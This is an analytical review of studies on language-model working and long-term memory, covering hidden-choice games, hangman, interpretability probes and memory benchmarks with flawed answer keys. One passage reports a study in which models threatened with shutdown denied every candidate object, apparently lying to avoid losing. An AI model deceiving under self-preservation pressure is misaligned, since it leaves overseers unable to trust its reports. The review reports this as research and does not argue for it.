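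The blood pressure example comes from *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025), which turns it into a test. A model reads a stream of entries such as "visual art: Braque", "tools: plunger" and "visual art: Pollock". The entries alternate among up to 46 categories, and each category is updated between 3 and 400 times. The model then has to give the latest value in every category. The right answer is unambiguous because it is always the category's last entry.

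Psychologists call this difficulty *proactive interference*, where old information gets in the way of new. In every model tested, accuracy fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of updates doubled. Medium-sized models scored perfectly at three updates and, with one exception, had fallen to zero by 400. The largest models declined more slowly. With few updates, most wrong answers were values that had just been replaced. As the number of updates grew, models gave much older values, and eventually many that had never appeared in the text.

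The increasing length of the text could also explain the result. To check this, Wang and Sun fixed the length and varied how many of the 46 categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5 percent with all 46. This rules out length as the whole cause, but it doesn't quite isolate interference, because the test changed how many things the model had to look up at once while the number of old values in each category stayed the same.

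Telling a model to forget the earlier values helped little, improving accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates. The remaining errors tended to be values from just before the instruction. The researchers got much better results by inserting a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values and the model answered, as though one task had finished and another was starting. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45. The old values were still in the text, so the model could evidently give them less weight, but a plain request was not enough to make it do so.

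These experiments ended in May 2025, and newer models may do much better. A product that can write and run code could also avoid the problem by keeping a table of the latest values. Wang and colleagues' 2026 study includes an easier version, in which people move between cities and the participant has to say where each now lives. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the maximum of 10, while human participants averaged 6.8. GPT-5.4 scored 8.8 when simply given the task and 10 when told to imitate a person with a limited memory. The imitation instructions also described the procedure more fully, which may explain the higher score.

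### Similar errors and similar mechanisms

In the ChatGPT study, the researchers argued that the model has a human-like limit because its scores fell at about the same point as people's. This is weak evidence, because nearly any difficulty with the task, such as drifting to 1-back, will make scores fall as *n* rises. The capacity limit also depended on a threshold of 1, which the researchers chose based on how hard the task seemed overall.

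In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), Dongyu Gong, who was also first author on the ChatGPT study, tested 15 fairly small models. The models saw three solved sequences first, and the record of earlier answers was always correct, so mistakes couldn't build up. In 76 of 90 cases, the version of the task that best fitted a model's answers was the one requested, and the exceptions were all small models at 4-back or above. The median d′ still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back, so misunderstanding the task doesn't fully explain the decline. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the number. At 2-back, the models wrongly answered "match" to 79 percent of nearby lures but only 4 percent of other non-matching letters. People also make more mistakes on lures.

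A model can mistake a lure for a match in at least two ways. Language models of this type use components called *attention heads*, which weight each earlier position in the text and pass on a blend of what is there. A head might put its weight on the wrong letter, or it might put it on the right one while traces of other letters elsewhere in the model interfere with the comparison. Both would produce the same wrong answers, so Gong had to look inside the models.

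When a model missed a real match, the attention heads that mattered most for the task were usually focused on the right position. They were focused elsewhere in only 16 percent of misses at 2-back and 7 percent at 3-back. On lures, the heads tended to focus on the lure because they respond to matching letters, but the model's internal activity also encoded that the letter was in the wrong position. A simple classifier Gong trained on this activity separated lures from real matches almost perfectly, while the model's own answers hardly distinguished them.

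Gong then changed the activity directly. Making the most important heads focus more sharply raised the median d′ by only 0.05. Partly erasing the identity of every letter except the correct one raised it by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 cases. Erasing an equally large random part of the activity made almost no difference. This is convincing evidence that these models, at least, had the information but failed to use it properly. The method is not a practical fix, because the experimenter has to know the correct letter in advance.

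Gong's results count against the earlier suggestion that the limit comes from the architecture. Gong trained very small models of the same general type only on the *n*-back task. Models with a single layer of attention got worse as *n* rose, for reasons specific to that design. Models with two layers and a suitable way of marking positions were close to perfect at every level up to 6-back. A state-space model, which has a different design, also got worse as *n* rose when Gong trained it from scratch. Evidently, different kinds of systems can show the same decline, and a standard design need not show it.

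Models can also match people's scores while making different mistakes. With Wang and colleagues' four-note software, two of the models could recall strings of up to seven digits, close to the average of 6.9 for people. But models using the software often left off the end of a string, which is unusual in people. After one wrong digit, they also got the next one wrong 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for people. When the researchers instead told models to behave like people with limited memories, the models made another kind of mistake. They often repeated the whole string with one or two wrong digits in the middle, and 87 percent of their wrong answers had the right number of digits, compared with 55 percent of people's.

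Comparing human and model errors also requires measuring interference in both directions. Wang and Sun asked only for the latest value, which shows how much old information disturbs new. According to *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), new information tends to disturb old more than the reverse when people are tested on word pairs straight after learning them. To find out whether models share this pattern, researchers would have to ask for early values as well as late ones. Wang and Sun do note that in earlier psychology experiments people's accuracy levelled off as outdated items accumulated, whereas the models' accuracy kept falling. But they did not test people on the 46-category version, so the two results come from rather different tasks.

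Gong thinks the fault in the models resembles what one theory of human working memory describes, where the items are all available but compete when a person tries to use one. This claim is more specific than the one about ChatGPT, and it has better evidence from the models. In people, a wrong answer could come from retrieving the wrong letter or from misusing the right one, and Gong acknowledges that this is hard to test.

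## Short-term memory for something never written down

The n-back task leaves the letters in view, but a tester can keep the answer out of the text by asking a model to think of something and not reveal it. A person who has thought of a number between 1 and 10 can answer questions about it a minute later without ever having said it or written it down. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested 17 language models for this ability in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They call it *latent state persistence*, which means that a model can hold information in its internal activity, without writing it down, and still use it in later messages.

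The idea goes back to an example in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023). A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then tries to guess it in twenty yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argued that the chatbot makes up each answer to fit the earlier ones, rather than choosing an object at the start. Fewer objects fit as the game goes on. To check this, they suggested that the user give up, ask what the object was, and then regenerate the reply. The chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits the same answers, whereas a player who had chosen an object at the start would name the same one both times.

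A series of consistent answers is therefore poor evidence that anyone has chosen an object. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the example into a classroom game and compares it to a version of twenty questions that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described. In Wheeler's version, the players secretly agree not to choose an object, and each gives any answer that fits the previous ones.

### Probabilities that should add up to 1

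Huang and colleagues asked each model to think of a whole number between 1 and 10 without saying it. After a reply saying it had done so, they asked about one number, such as "Is the number you're thinking of 4?", and the model had to answer yes or no. They did this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, starting a new conversation each time.

Suppose a player really does pick a number every time and answers honestly. Let *p<sub>i</sub>* be the share of games in which she picks the number *i*. She says yes to "Is it *i*?" exactly when she has picked *i*, so the probability of a yes to that question is also *p<sub>i</sub>*. Since she always picks one of the ten numbers,

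P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + *p*<sub>10</sub> = 1.

She can pick some numbers more often than others. If she picks 7 in 40 percent of games, 3 in 20 percent, and each of the other eight numbers in 5 percent, the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 + 8 × 0.05 = 1. But she has to pick before she hears the question, because otherwise the question could influence her choice.

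| Model | Sum of "yes" probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 0.205 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.640 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.980 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 1.085 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.195 |

Seven of the 17 models, including GPT-4.1, never said yes. Huang and colleagues think these models were judging how likely a guess is to be right. Any particular guess at a number between 1 and 10 is probably wrong, so "no" is always the more plausible reply.

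When models did say yes, they most often said it to 7, a number people also often choose. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 60.5 percent of conversations and to 6 in 20 percent, but never to 1 or 2. Larger models did not reliably have sums closer to 1. Llama 3.1 70B had a sum of 0.465, which was further from 1 than the sum for the much smaller 8B version.

A sum of 0 is fairly good evidence that a model was not both holding a number and answering honestly about it, but weaker evidence that it held no number. Huang and colleagues told models to think of a number "but don't say it to me". A model that took this to forbid confirming a correct guess would deny all ten numbers even if it had one in mind.

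A sum of 1 is much weaker evidence. A program that says yes at random one time in ten also has a sum of 1, though it has no number in mind. With 200 conversations per number, chance could easily put the measured sum for such a program anywhere between about 0.87 and 1.13, so the figures for Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o are both compatible with a true sum of exactly 1.

GPT-4o's sum for 1 to 10 was apparently a coincidence. Huang and colleagues repeated the game with other ranges, and a player who holds a number in mind should have a sum of 1 in all of them. GPT-4o's sum was 0 for 1 to 2, 2.18 for 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. They report the other ranges only for this model, so Llama 3.1 8B's 0.980 could be a coincidence as well.

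They also suggest that the game could identify a machine in a Turing test, because a sum far from 1 would indicate that the player isn't human. By that standard, Llama 3.1 8B would pass for a human, but GPT-4.1, a far more capable model, would not.

A tester could learn more from the same question by copying one conversation ten times and asking about a different number in each copy. A player who holds a number in mind would say yes in exactly one copy. The program that says yes at random would do so only 39 percent of the time. A model that says yes to 7 and no to everything else would also pass, but it is hard to say whether such a model is failing, because it might really have a 7 in mind. Whether it does depends on how the model works inside.

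### Sixty objects and 250 questions

Huang and colleagues' second experiment is closer to twenty questions. The model is asked to think of an object and then answer questions such as "Is it heavier than an elephant?" The questions compare the object with 60 reference objects by volume, length, weight, density or hardness. The model fails if its answers contradict each other, for instance by calling the object both heavier than an elephant and lighter than a cat. It passes if it answers 250 questions without a contradiction.

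GPT-4o mini failed all 200 trials, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o finished 13.5 percent of its trials. Huang and colleagues argue that a player with an object in mind only has to compare it with the one in the question, which is as easy at question 200 as at question 2. A model without an object has to check its answer against everything it has already said, which gets harder as the game goes on.

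If they are right, GPT-4o should do well once it has an object. They tested this by giving the model the correct rankings of the objects, a reminder of its own object at every step, or both.

| Help for GPT-4o | Trials finished | Average questions before a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 75 |
| Rankings | 3.0% | 55 |
| Reminder of its object | 21.0% | 68 |
| Rankings and reminder | 27.5% | 88 |

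Huang and colleagues take the bottom row as confirmation that the main problem is keeping the object in mind. But GPT-4o still failed 145 of 200 trials when it was given its object and the correct rankings to consult, compared with 173 with no help. The help removed about a sixth of the failures, so most of them must have some other cause.

The length of the game may explain much of why GPT-4o scored low. A player who slips on one question in 200 will get through 250 questions without a slip only 29 percent of the time (0.995<sup>250</sup> ≈ 0.29), which is close to GPT-4o's best result. With one slip in 125 questions, the figure is 13 percent, close to its result without help. If every slip causes a contradiction, the help reduced GPT-4o's error rate from about 0.8 percent of questions to 0.5 percent. Both rates are low, and a person answering 250 questions about a secret object might well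 do worse, though Huang and colleagues report no human scores.

Some of the questions may also have no clear answer. Each object appears in only one of the five rankings, so the rankings place a cat between a dictionary and a bicycle by weight but don't show whether it is denser than plastic. That is an odd question to ask about a cat, and knowing that the object is a cat doesn't help much in answering it. Contradictions about density rose from 27 without help to 46 with both kinds of help, and became the most common type.

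### A card trick without cards

Stage magicians who pretend to read minds sometimes rely on arithmetic that always comes out the same way. The third experiment, Mathematical Mentalism, uses a routine of this kind, and the model has to carry it out on four numbers that it has only thought of. If the numbers are 3, 8, 5 and 2, it might go like this:

| Instruction | List afterwards |
|---|---|
| Think of four numbers | 3 8 5 2 |
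| Repeat them | 3 8 5 2 3 8 5 2 |
| Move the first two to the end | 5 2 3 8 5 2 3 8 |
| Move the first three somewhere into the middle | 8 5 5 2 3 2 3 8 |
| Set the first number aside (8) | 5 5 2 3 2 3 8 |
| Move the first number into the middle | 5 2 5 3 2 3 8 |
| Remove the first two | 5 3 2 3 8 |
| Move the first number to the end, seven times | 2 3 8 5 3 |
| Remove the second number and move the first to the end, four times | 8 |

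The last number left always equals the one set aside. Once the list repeats itself, the fourth and eighth numbers are the same. Moving the first three numbers into the middle brings the fourth to the front, where the player sets it aside, and leaves its match at the end. The later steps never remove that match. The trick still works if the experimenter varies some of the quantities, such as how many numbers to remove.

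At the end, the model has to give both numbers, and it succeeds if they match. Without written reasoning, most models almost never succeeded. GPT-4o mini succeeded in none of 150 trials, the August 2024 GPT-4o in 3, and Llama 3.1 405B did best with 39. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's success rate from 3 percent to 32 percent. Among models that always reason before answering, o4-mini succeeded in 54 trials, o3-mini in 145 and DeepSeek-R1 in all 150.

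DeepSeek-R1 could have got its perfect score without remembering anything. All the instructions are still in the context window at the final question, so a model that reasons in writing can make up four numbers then and work through the whole routine. Huang and colleagues similarly call written reasoning a way around the missing ability.

A model could also pass without doing even that much. The score depends only on whether the two numbers match, so "7 and 7" is always correct. The number 7 appears in about two-thirds of the correct answers from o1-mini and o4-mini, which suggests a preference for it here too. If the researchers had also asked for the original four numbers, they could have checked the result by running the routine themselves.

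The failures are just as ambiguous. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, people could repeat about seven digits on average, and this routine involves rearranging a list of eight. Most people would probably fail without pencil and paper, but that wouldn't show that they had never thought of any numbers.

GPT-4.1 has no score because it often refused to answer, objecting that it had not received any numbers. Huang and colleagues treat this as a mistake. But if the model had not chosen four numbers, it described the situation more accurately than the models that answered as if they had.

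### What the architecture allows

Huang and colleagues blame the results on the design of current language models, which they say have nowhere to keep something without writing it down. This is only partly true. As a model processes each token, its attention heads compute two sets of numbers for that position, called a *key* and a *value*. At later tokens, the heads use the keys to weight each earlier position, then blend the values according to those weights. The software normally saves these numbers in a *key-value cache* so the model doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

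The cache can hold information that isn't written in the text. While processing the acknowledgement "Got it!", a model could in principle choose 7 and leave a trace of the choice in the keys and values at that position. It could then use the trace three messages later without having written the number. This would work even if the company deleted the cache between messages, because the model would recompute the same keys and values from the same text, apart from small rounding differences.

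A random choice cannot persist in this way. For the same text, the model always computes the same probabilities for the next token. Chance comes in only when the software uses those probabilities to pick a token. If that token is "DONE" in every conversation, every conversation leaves the model in the same state, and it cannot be holding a 3 in one and a 7 in another. If the number differs from game to game, the text must differ too, even if only in whether the model writes "Got it!" or "Okay!"

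Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, demonstrated this with two newer models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Each model was given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When it was later asked which option it had chosen, its answers ranged over all ten. When Shkolnikov added a line to the system prompt stating that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 percent. In another version, Shkolnikov had software pick an option at random and added it to the conversation history. The models' answers matched that option about 99 percent of the time.

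The results are also evidence against the model having a favourite option that it hadn't written down, at least in these two models. A model that had firmly settled on option 8 while reading the instructions should have favoured 8 when asked.

This changes how to read an earlier study. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models secretly choose one of ten items and answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After each answer, they copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model which item it had chosen. When the items were numbers, GPT-4o's reply changed on 43 percent of turns, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed every time. Luo and colleagues concluded that the models' hidden goals were drifting.

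Shkolnikov objects that each new question changes the text, so the model may be computing a new answer from new input, with no earlier choice to drift from. In Shkolnikov's own tests, replies changed in a similar way when the models had made no choice, and almost never changed when the choice was in the text. I see no reason to prefer Luo and colleagues' reading based only on the replies they collected.

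Luo and colleagues showed that training can make such replies steadier. They trained Qwen 2.5 14B to keep its probabilities close to those it gave the first time they asked, and the share of turns on which its reply changed fell from 37 to 14 percent. The architecture therefore allows a fairly stable unwritten preference, though the reply still changed at least once in 95 percent of the games.

The same reasoning limits what Huang and colleagues' number game can detect. Their acknowledgement appears to be the same sentence in every conversation. If so, a model could only hold the same number every time, and the ideal result would be a yes to that number in all 200 conversations and a no to the other nine. GPT-4o came close when Huang and colleagues lowered its *temperature*, which controls how often the software picks a less likely token, from the usual 1 to 0.1. It then said yes to 7 in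 89.5 percent of conversations, to 6 in 8.5 percent, and almost never to anything else.

Temperature affects only how the software picks a word, such as "yes", from the model's probabilities, so lowering it changed nothing inside the model before it answered. But GPT-4o's sum ranged from 0.84 to 1.245 across the temperatures and similar settings tested. A measure of what a model is holding in memory should not depend on these settings.

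### Secrets on a notepad

Shanahan and colleagues had pointed out that a chatbot could easily fix the problem by recording its object in notes that the user doesn't see. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, built and tested systems that keep such notes. In hangman, the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. The ordinary chat products running GPT-5.1 (ChatGPT), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all failed as hosts.

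Baldelli and colleagues argue that such failures are unavoidable for a system that sees only the public conversation. Suppose the board shows two blanks followed by "zz", which fits both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. The correct answer is yes if the secret word is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the conversation is the same either way, so the model is equally likely to say yes in both cases and can't always be right in both.

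The proof works for a word that varies from game to game. It doesn't rule out a model that always uses "jazz" when a game begins in a particular way, because such a model never has to host with "fuzz" as its word. Baldelli and colleagues state their conclusion more broadly, as a limit on any system that has access only to the conversation.

To test whether the model was holding a word in memory, they stopped each game after four turns and made several copies. In one copy they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others they asked whether the word was one of several candidates that fitted the letters on the board. The model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed, rejected the other candidates, and had not given the word away earlier. They ran 50 games in each condition.

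| What the model could see in hangman | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and a private notepad | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

The middle row concerns the text that reasoning models write before they answer, which chat products generally hide from the user. According to Baldelli and colleagues, standard chat interfaces discard this text after each turn. A model might write "I'll choose 'jazz'" in its hidden reasoning but no longer have access to that sentence when the first guess arrives. For Qwen3 32B, whether the harness kept the reasoning made the difference between 4 and 94 percent, so a tester needs to know whether a product keeps it.

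Whether a model's earlier reasoning is kept also seems to vary. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a blog post, discusses developer interfaces that put a digital signature on blocks of reasoning. There would be little point in signing a block that never left the company's servers, so programmers can presumably send some earlier reasoning back. But keeping all of it takes a lot of text, about ten times as much as the notepad in Baldelli and colleagues' tests.

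The notepad worked best when the harness made the model update it on every turn. When using the notepad was optional, Qwen3 32B's score fell from 92 to 12 percent. Four existing memory products scored only 0 to 14 percent on hangman, because they save what people have said in the conversation and the secret word never appears there.

In a second task, the model played a patient with a secret illness while a simulated medical student asked about symptoms. GPT-OSS 120B passed 26 percent of these games with access only to the conversation. It may have worked out the most likely illness from its own earlier answers each time, which would produce consistent replies without any memory of a choice. Qwen3 32B passed only 18 percent even with the notepad. It often named the illness during the conversation, and these failures to keep the secret don't show that it forgot the illness.

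Some models without a stored secret failed by confirming several candidates, and others by denying them all. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) also copied games of twenty questions and asked about a different object in each copy. They treat denying every object as lying. Neither Qwen3 235B nor Gemini 2.5 Flash did this without a threat, but when the system prompt threatened to shut the model down if it lost, Qwen denied every object in 42 percent of games and Gemini in 27 percent.

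GPT-4.1 also denied every number in Huang and colleagues' game, where it faced no threat. Marioriyad and colleagues, however, required the model to write down its chosen object in a separate field on every turn, so its denials could contradict a recorded choice. The change under threat shows that the pressure mattered. But when a model has never written down a choice, denying every option is weak evidence of lying and may only mean that it has nothing to confirm.

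A private notepad makes a product better at hangman, which is what matters for most purposes. But playing well with a notepad doesn't show latent state persistence, because the word is in the text, hidden only from the player. The notepad is external memory by Zhang and colleagues' definition.

### Looking for the choice inside the model

Behaviour alone can't show whether GPT-4o held a 7 in memory or just tended to say yes when someone mentioned 7, but the two should look different inside the model. If it held a 7, its internal activity should contain some trace of the number when it acknowledged the instruction, before anyone asked about a number.

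*Hidden Commitment* (2026) looked for similar traces in another task. Models read two documents that supported different answers, and the researchers used a simple readout of the models' internal activity to identify which document they would follow. In a Qwen model, the readout scored 0.994, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Gemma model gave a similar result. When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the readout still tracked the one the model later used.

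However, this worked well only when the model was about to produce its answer. In Qwen, readouts at the end of the prompt and at the start of the response were much weaker. This suggests that the model settled on a document late, although a simple readout can miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) looks for an answer that a model has settled on before writing it, using a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activity. The test covers only 22 responses, 16 with one answer and six with the other, and one of the first model's 36 layers. The paper calls this evidence preliminary.

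In the number game, a tester could also swap activity between conversations, as in the earlier example of "Ruth" and "Anna". She could list the ten numbers in different orders until she found some openings that lead the model to say 3 and others that lead it to say 7. Then she could copy the activity at the acknowledgement from a "3" conversation into a "7" conversation. If the model still says 7, it is probably working out a favourite from the opening text each time somebody asks.

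## Long-term memory measured by questions about old conversations

The number game, hangman and the n-back task each take place within one conversation, but people who use a chatbot for months expect it to remember earlier conversations too. If Ruth mentions a nut allergy in March, she would like the chatbot to allow for it when she asks for a recipe in June. Researchers usually test this long-term memory by giving a system old conversations and then asking questions about them. The two best-known tests are LoCoMo and LongMemEval.

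### How the tests are built

Maharana, Lee and colleagues introduced LoCoMo in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (2024). They had language models play pairs of characters who keep in touch over many sessions. Each model got a personality and a timeline of connected life events to talk about, and human annotators then edited the conversations to remove inconsistencies. The conversations averaged 300 turns and 9,000 tokens in the first version of the paper, and 600 turns and 16,000 tokens in the version published later that year.

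Later studies generally use a release of ten conversations with 1,986 questions. *AMA* (2026) counts 841 questions that need one fact, 282 that need several, 321 about time, and 96 that also need general knowledge. The other 446 are adversarial questions, which ask about something the conversation doesn't support, so the system should decline to answer.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that LoCoMo's characters chat with each other, while people mostly talk to chatbots to get things done. Their test, *LongMemEval*, therefore uses conversations between a user and an assistant. Human experts wrote its 500 questions with help from a language model, and broke each answer down into the facts it depends on. Language models then produced conversations in which the user reveals those facts in passing. For example, the user might mention that she bought a car last month while asking for help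 with car insurance. Wu and colleagues mixed these conversations with unrelated ones and dated them all to make a history for each question. The standard history is about 115,000 tokens long, and a larger version has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

The simplest questions ask for a detail that the user or assistant mentioned in one session, or for advice that fits a preference the user expressed there. Harder ones require combining information from up to six sessions, depend on dates, or concern facts that have changed. Thirty questions have a false premise, and the right response is to say that the information is missing.

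*Beyond the Context Window* (Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit, 2026) quotes one of the questions about changed facts: "How often do I attend yoga classes to help with my anxiety?" The user says twice a week in an early session and three times a week in a later one, so the correct answer is three.

LoCoMo originally scored answers by *F1*, which is twice the number of words the answer shares with the reference answer, divided by the total number of words in both. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) shows why this works badly. Asked what pets Melanie has, a system replied, "I have a dog named Luna and two cats named Oliver and Bailey." The reference answer was "Two cats and a dog." By a simple count, the reply has 13 words, including all five in the reference answer, so F1 is 2 × 5 / 18, or 0.56. The wrong answer "Two cats and a parrot" would score higher, at 0.8.

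Wu and colleagues instead had GPT-4o compare each answer with the reference, and found that its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 97 percent of the time. Developers of memory products now mostly use a model to grade LoCoMo answers too.

### A history short enough to reread

A history of 115,000 tokens fits in the context window of many current models, and a LoCoMo conversation is much shorter. A model with no memory system can therefore reread everything before answering each question. In *Proposal*, Penfield calls the standard version of LongMemEval "a better context window test than a memory test".

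This was less of a problem when the test came out, because models were bad at using such long texts. GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the questions correctly when Wu and colleagues gave it only the relevant sessions, but 61 percent when they gave it the whole history. Llama 3.1 70B's score fell from 74 to 33 percent.

Wu and colleagues also tried two commercial products with memory features, ChatGPT and Coze. People typed in much shorter histories of three to six sessions, then asked one of 97 questions in a new session. GPT-4o answered 92 percent of the questions correctly when it could read the full history. ChatGPT running GPT-4o got 58 percent, and Coze running the same model got 33 percent. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chats went on, and Coze often failed to save facts the user had mentioned indirectly. Both products had received all the information they needed,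 so the gap between their scores and the 92 percent shows that their memory software lost much of it.

Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit made the same comparison with newer models. Their memory system was Mem0, open-source software that uses a language model to extract short facts from old conversations. For each question, it retrieves the 20 saved facts closest in meaning and gives them to the model that answers. They also used PersonaMem v2, which tests whether a system's answers stay consistent with a user's habits, preferences and personal history.

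| Dataset (average length of history) | Mem0, answers by GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini, full history | GPT-OSS 120B, full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo (16,000 tokens) | 57.7% | 92.9% | 81.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 (23,000 tokens) | 62.5% | 69.8% | 60.5% |
| LongMemEval (102,000 tokens) | 49.0% | 82.4% | 48.2% |

GPT-5 mini did better by rereading the full history on all three datasets. The first two columns are the ones to compare, because the same model answers in both. On LongMemEval, Mem0 appears to match the full history when compared with GPT-OSS 120B alone, but that comparison changes the model as well as the memory.

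Mem0 often lost the detail needed to answer a question. In the yoga example, it had saved "twice a week" and missed the change to three. For a question about the number of days between two museum visits, Mem0 had recorded only that the user was interested in art-themed day trips, and the model answered "0 days" instead of seven. The gap was smaller on PersonaMem v2, probably because stable preferences are easier to save as short facts.

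These results cover only one memory system, which used the small GPT-5 nano to extract facts, and a better system might lose less. The grader was also GPT-5 mini, which may score answers from its own family of models too highly. This should have little effect on the comparison between the first two columns, since GPT-5 mini wrote the answers in both.

On LongMemEval, Mem0 was less accurate than rereading the full history, and it also cost more because the benchmark asks only one question about each history. Extracting facts with Mem0 cost 4.35 cents per history, and answering a question cost about 0.13 cents more, while rereading cost about 2.9 cents per question.

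A real user might ask many questions about the same history. Companies often charge much less for text that a model has just processed, so Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit assumed a 90 percent discount after the first question. They calculated that ten questions would then cost 5.7 cents with Mem0 and 5.9 cents with the full history, while 20 questions would cost 7.0 and 9.5 cents.

They did not measure costs on the other two datasets. They calculate that Mem0 becomes cheaper at the 13th question for a history of 30,000 tokens, which is longer than any in those datasets. LoCoMo has about 200 questions per conversation, so Mem0 would probably cost less there, but it is 35 percentage points less accurate.

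### What three scores would show

Neither comparison includes a no-memory baseline. The invented example below gives all three scores for one model answering 100 questions about Ruth's old chats.

| What the model has (invented example) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The questions only | 20 |
| The questions and all the old chats | 80 |
| The questions and whatever a memory system retrieves | 65 |

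The memory system scored 65, which is 45 points more than the model with no history, so it must have carried useful information over from the old chats. The score alone would not show this, because the model might have reached 65 by guessing.

This model scores 60 points higher when it can read all of the old chats than without them. If the difference were only five points, the test would be nearly useless for comparing memory systems, because a perfect one would hardly do better than guessing.

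The score is 15 points lower with the memory system than with rereading the full history. The developer can't tell from this difference whether the software failed to save the information or saved it and failed to find it. A memory system could also score higher than rereading, say 85, without holding anything the transcript left out, if a few relevant notes are easier to use than a long transcript.

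The model also gets 20 questions wrong when it has the full chat history, and the memory system doesn't cause those errors. Giving the model only the relevant chats, as Wu and colleagues did, would help explain them. If it then answered 90 questions correctly, the length of the full history would account for ten of the errors. The other ten might come from weak reasoning or a faulty answer key.

Questions that a system should decline to answer can inflate the score of a system with no memory. A program that replies "I don't know" to everything would get all 446 adversarial questions in LoCoMo right, which would give it 22 percent on the full set. It would get 6 percent on LongMemEval. These questions are worth including because a product that invents memories is a nuisance, but they need a separate score.

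Common sense can also produce correct answers. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) criticizes both benchmarks for mixing memory with inference. As examples, it gives LoCoMo questions whose answers are "Contemporary" and "Middle-class or wealthy", which nobody in the conversation needs to have said. A system that guesses well from a few hints could score higher than one that has stored every fact but avoids guessing.

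### Wrong answer keys and generous graders

penfieldlabs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked LoCoMo's answer key against the conversations and found 99 errors in 1,540 questions, or 6.4 percent. Some reference answers contain facts that appear nowhere in the conversation. The auditors have proposed a benchmark of their own, which gives them a reason to look hard for faults, but another check found a similar rate. In *LazyMem* (2026), three expert annotators went through a model grader's decisions and found 19 reference answers with errors, such as the wrong date or the wrong person, among 314 questions. That is 6.1 percent.

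If the audit is right, a system that answers every question correctly should score about 93.6 percent. *Synthius-Mem* reports 94.4 percent. It may have used a somewhat different set of questions, but at this level a higher score could mean that a system's answers match more of the errors in the answer key, or that the grader overlooks those errors.

The error rate also varies with the kind of question. *Mnemosyne* (2025), which describes another memory system, reports a manual review of general-knowledge questions that the system was marked as failing. The reviewers judged many of the system's answers better than the reference answers. The developers were assessing their own system, but their finding is consistent with the independent checks.

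Graders can also be too generous. A widely used grading prompt, which *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) reproduces, instructs the model to accept an answer "as long as it touches on the same topic as the gold answer". The prompt's example is a question about what someone bought in Hawaii, with the reference answer "A shell necklace". Under that instruction, the vague answer "some jewellery" and the wrong answer "a shell bracelet" could both pass. penfieldlabs gave a LoCoMo grader deliberately wrong answers, and it accepted up to 63 percent of them.

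Other checks have found model graders quite reliable. In *EvalMem* (2026), the grader agreed with people on 96.7 percent of answers, and switching to a second grader changed the average LoCoMo score by at most 0.6 percentage points. *EverMemOS* (2026) reports grader accuracy above 98 percent on 50 questions. *A-TMA* (2026) found only 72 percent agreement on 50 LoCoMo answers when the grader could choose "partially correct", but most disagreements were about partial credit.

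These results are compatible with the audit. Most answers from memory systems are plainly right or plainly wrong, so a grader can do well on them and still accept a wrong answer that sounds close. As systems improve, close misses may make up more of the remaining errors, which would make a lenient grader a bigger problem. The people who checked the graders for *EvalMem* and *EverMemOS* used the same reference answers as the graders. If a reference answer was wrong, they would have made the same mistake as the grader, so high agreement is not evidence that the answer key is correct.

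### Scores that rivals calculate differently

Companies that sell memory software publish LoCoMo scores to show that their products are better than others, but they often calculate the scores in different ways. *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of the 446 adversarial questions have no reference answer in the data file, so the scoring code that comes with Mem0 can't score them properly. AutoMem, which makes a memory product, discovered that the same gap had raised its score. Its code checked whether each reply contained the reference text. Since every reply contains an empty text, the code marked every reply to these questions correct, and AutoMem scored 100 percent on them.

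AutoMem's scoring code also compared dates incorrectly, which gave the product a score of 22.2 percent on questions about time. After AutoMem fixed the code, the score was 92.06 percent. This difference is larger than the one Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit found between Mem0 and the full history.

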